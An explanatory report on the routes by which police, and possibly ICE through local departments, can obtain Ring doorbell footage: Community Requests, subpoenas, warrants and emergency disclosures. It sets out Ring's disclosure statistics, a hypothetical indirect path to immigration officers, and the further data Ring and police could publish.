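To make a Community Request, an investigator uses Axon's software to draw a boundary on a map around the crime scene, then adds an investigation code and a time window, according to Ring. Consumer Reports' *Can Federal Law Enforcement Access Your Ring Doorbell Videos?* (2026) says the window can be up to 12 hours. Ring posts the request publicly in Neighbors and notifies owners inside the boundary. Police can't see who ignored it, according to a Siminoff blog post quoted by WBUR (2025).

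Any clips an owner sends go directly to Axon Evidence, where police store digital evidence, according to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*. A Ring spokesperson told Consumer Reports that customers can't ask that their footage be kept from other police agencies, and the magazine adds that they have no way to get it deleted. An owner who shares a clip for one investigation therefore can't control how police use it later.

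If police don't want to ask the owner, they can seek a subpoena or a search warrant. Under Ring's guidelines for law enforcement, a subpoena, which usually involves no real review by a judge, can get them the owner's name, address and billing details but not her videos. A search warrant can get them the videos too. Ring says it notifies the owner before complying, unless the law forbids this or Ring sees clear signs that someone has used its products illegally. It also says it objects to overbroad demands, such as a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city.

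With end-to-end encryption, Ring has no readable video to give police, even under a warrant. TAKE limits police access through Ring but doesn't rule it out, because Ring holds the key to each new video for 24 hours. Police can also obtain recordings by serving a legal order on the owner, even if she stores them at home.

In an emergency, Ring can give police video without a warrant or the owner's consent. Police fill in a form describing an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and Ring decides whether the danger is real. Siminoff told Pogue that these cases are very rare but wouldn't say how rare. In a letter dated July 1, 2022, Amazon disclosed that Ring had done this 11 times so far that year, according to Fortune's *Amazon handed Ring footage to police without user consent* (2022). That is rare for a company with millions of customers, but the figure is more than four years old.

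Legal demands are much more common. In 2019, Ring received 536 search warrants and provided some or all of the information requested for 423 (79%) of them, according to Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests*. It provided nothing in response to more than half of the 162 subpoenas it received. Legal demands rose another 65% in 2021, and more than 85% of that year's demands were search warrants, according to IAPP's *Ring reports providing record amount of doorbell footage to authorities*.

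The newest press count seems to be from the first half of 2023. Ring received more than 2,000 requests in those six months and handed over video in 40% of cases, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon's Ring app will no longer make it easy for cops*. That is about 800 cases, or more than four a day. Requests came in at more than five times the 2019 rate, though Ring had probably gained many customers in between.

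Ring made hundreds of disclosures in six months, a tiny number compared with its millions of cameras, and courts approved most of the demands for video. One demand can cover several people, though. All Global News' *Ring Won't Disclose User Data Shared with Police* reports that Ring, unlike most big technology companies, left the number of affected users out of its reports and declined to provide it. The counts also exclude clips that owners gave to police voluntarily, and Ring doesn't seem to publish a total for those.

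### How video could reach ICE

Besides denying that it shares video with ICE, Ring told the product review site Wirecutter that the agency "cannot initiate Community Requests," according to IBTimes UK's *Can ICE Access Ring Cameras and Track People Using AI?*. But beSpacific's *Activists Say Ring Cameras Are Being Used by ICE* points out that Ring did not say ICE could never get video through legal demands. That claim would have been false, because a federal agency with a valid search warrant has the same power to obtain video as a local police department.

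ICE often relies on subpoenas and warrants that its own officials issue. *Mario Trujillo's Techdirt Profile* (2026) includes a post about social media companies that resisted ICE subpoenas meant to unmask anonymous users. Under Ring's guidelines, ICE could use such a subpoena to get a camera owner's name and address, but it would need a court order to get the owner's recordings.

The other path goes through local police. Suppose a department is investigating a stolen car and posts a Community Request. An owner sends in 20 minutes of video from her street, which happens to show a neighbor leaving for work. The clip goes into the department's evidence system. A month later, ICE asks the department to help find that neighbor, and a detective passes the clip on. ICE has never dealt with Ring, so Ring's denial is still true, and the owner may never find out. Privacy-Web's *Ring deurbel in VS deelt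 niets met ICE of wel* (2026), from a Dutch privacy site, described a similar path in January. Some states and cities restrict police cooperation with ICE, which would block this path there.

No one seems to have documented local police passing Ring video to immigration officers. The best evidence that they could is that local officers ran nationwide Flock searches for ICE, as *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) reports. Senator Ron Wyden's research, cited by Consumer Reports, found that Homeland Security agencies had also obtained Flock data by coordinating with local departments. So some local police do pass surveillance data to immigration officers, even when the company that collected it says it gives those officers no direct access.

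Ring clips are less useful for this purpose. Flock lets a department search other departments' plate records, so one cooperative officer can look for a car across the country. A Ring clip is stored in the files of a particular case, and someone has to know it is there. Ring clips may well have been used this way somewhere, given that about 2,000 departments use Community Requests, but there is no sign that it happens routinely.

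Police could also request footage specifically to help ICE. Ring told Consumer Reports that local agencies "can only request videos for themselves." Since requests are public, people would notice one that was openly about immigration, but not one that gave a false reason.

### What Ring and the police could disclose

Ring could settle part of the argument about owners' consent by publishing what share of eligible cameras take part in Search Party and how many owners have ever opened the setting. It could learn more by asking every owner to choose whether to take part. If most said yes, critics would have to drop the charge that the network depends on people not noticing it.

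Ring could publish up-to-date counts of warrants, emergency disclosures and affected accounts, and list federal agencies separately from local ones. The 2019 table sorts demands by type, not by agency, so a warrant from ICE would look the same as one from a county sheriff. Ring would disclose much of this if it answered Krishnamoorthi's questions about federal requests and contracts.

Ring probably can't say where a clip goes after police receive it. Departments could check their records for Ring videos they have passed to federal agencies, and journalists could request those records under public records laws, which is how the Flock searches became public.

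More disclosure would help less for people who walk past the cameras. Amazon doesn't claim that passersby consent to Familiar Faces, so the two sides mostly agree on what happens to them but disagree about whether Ring should need their permission to measure their faces. That question is now up to legislators and Judge Evanson's court, except in the few places where it has already been settled.
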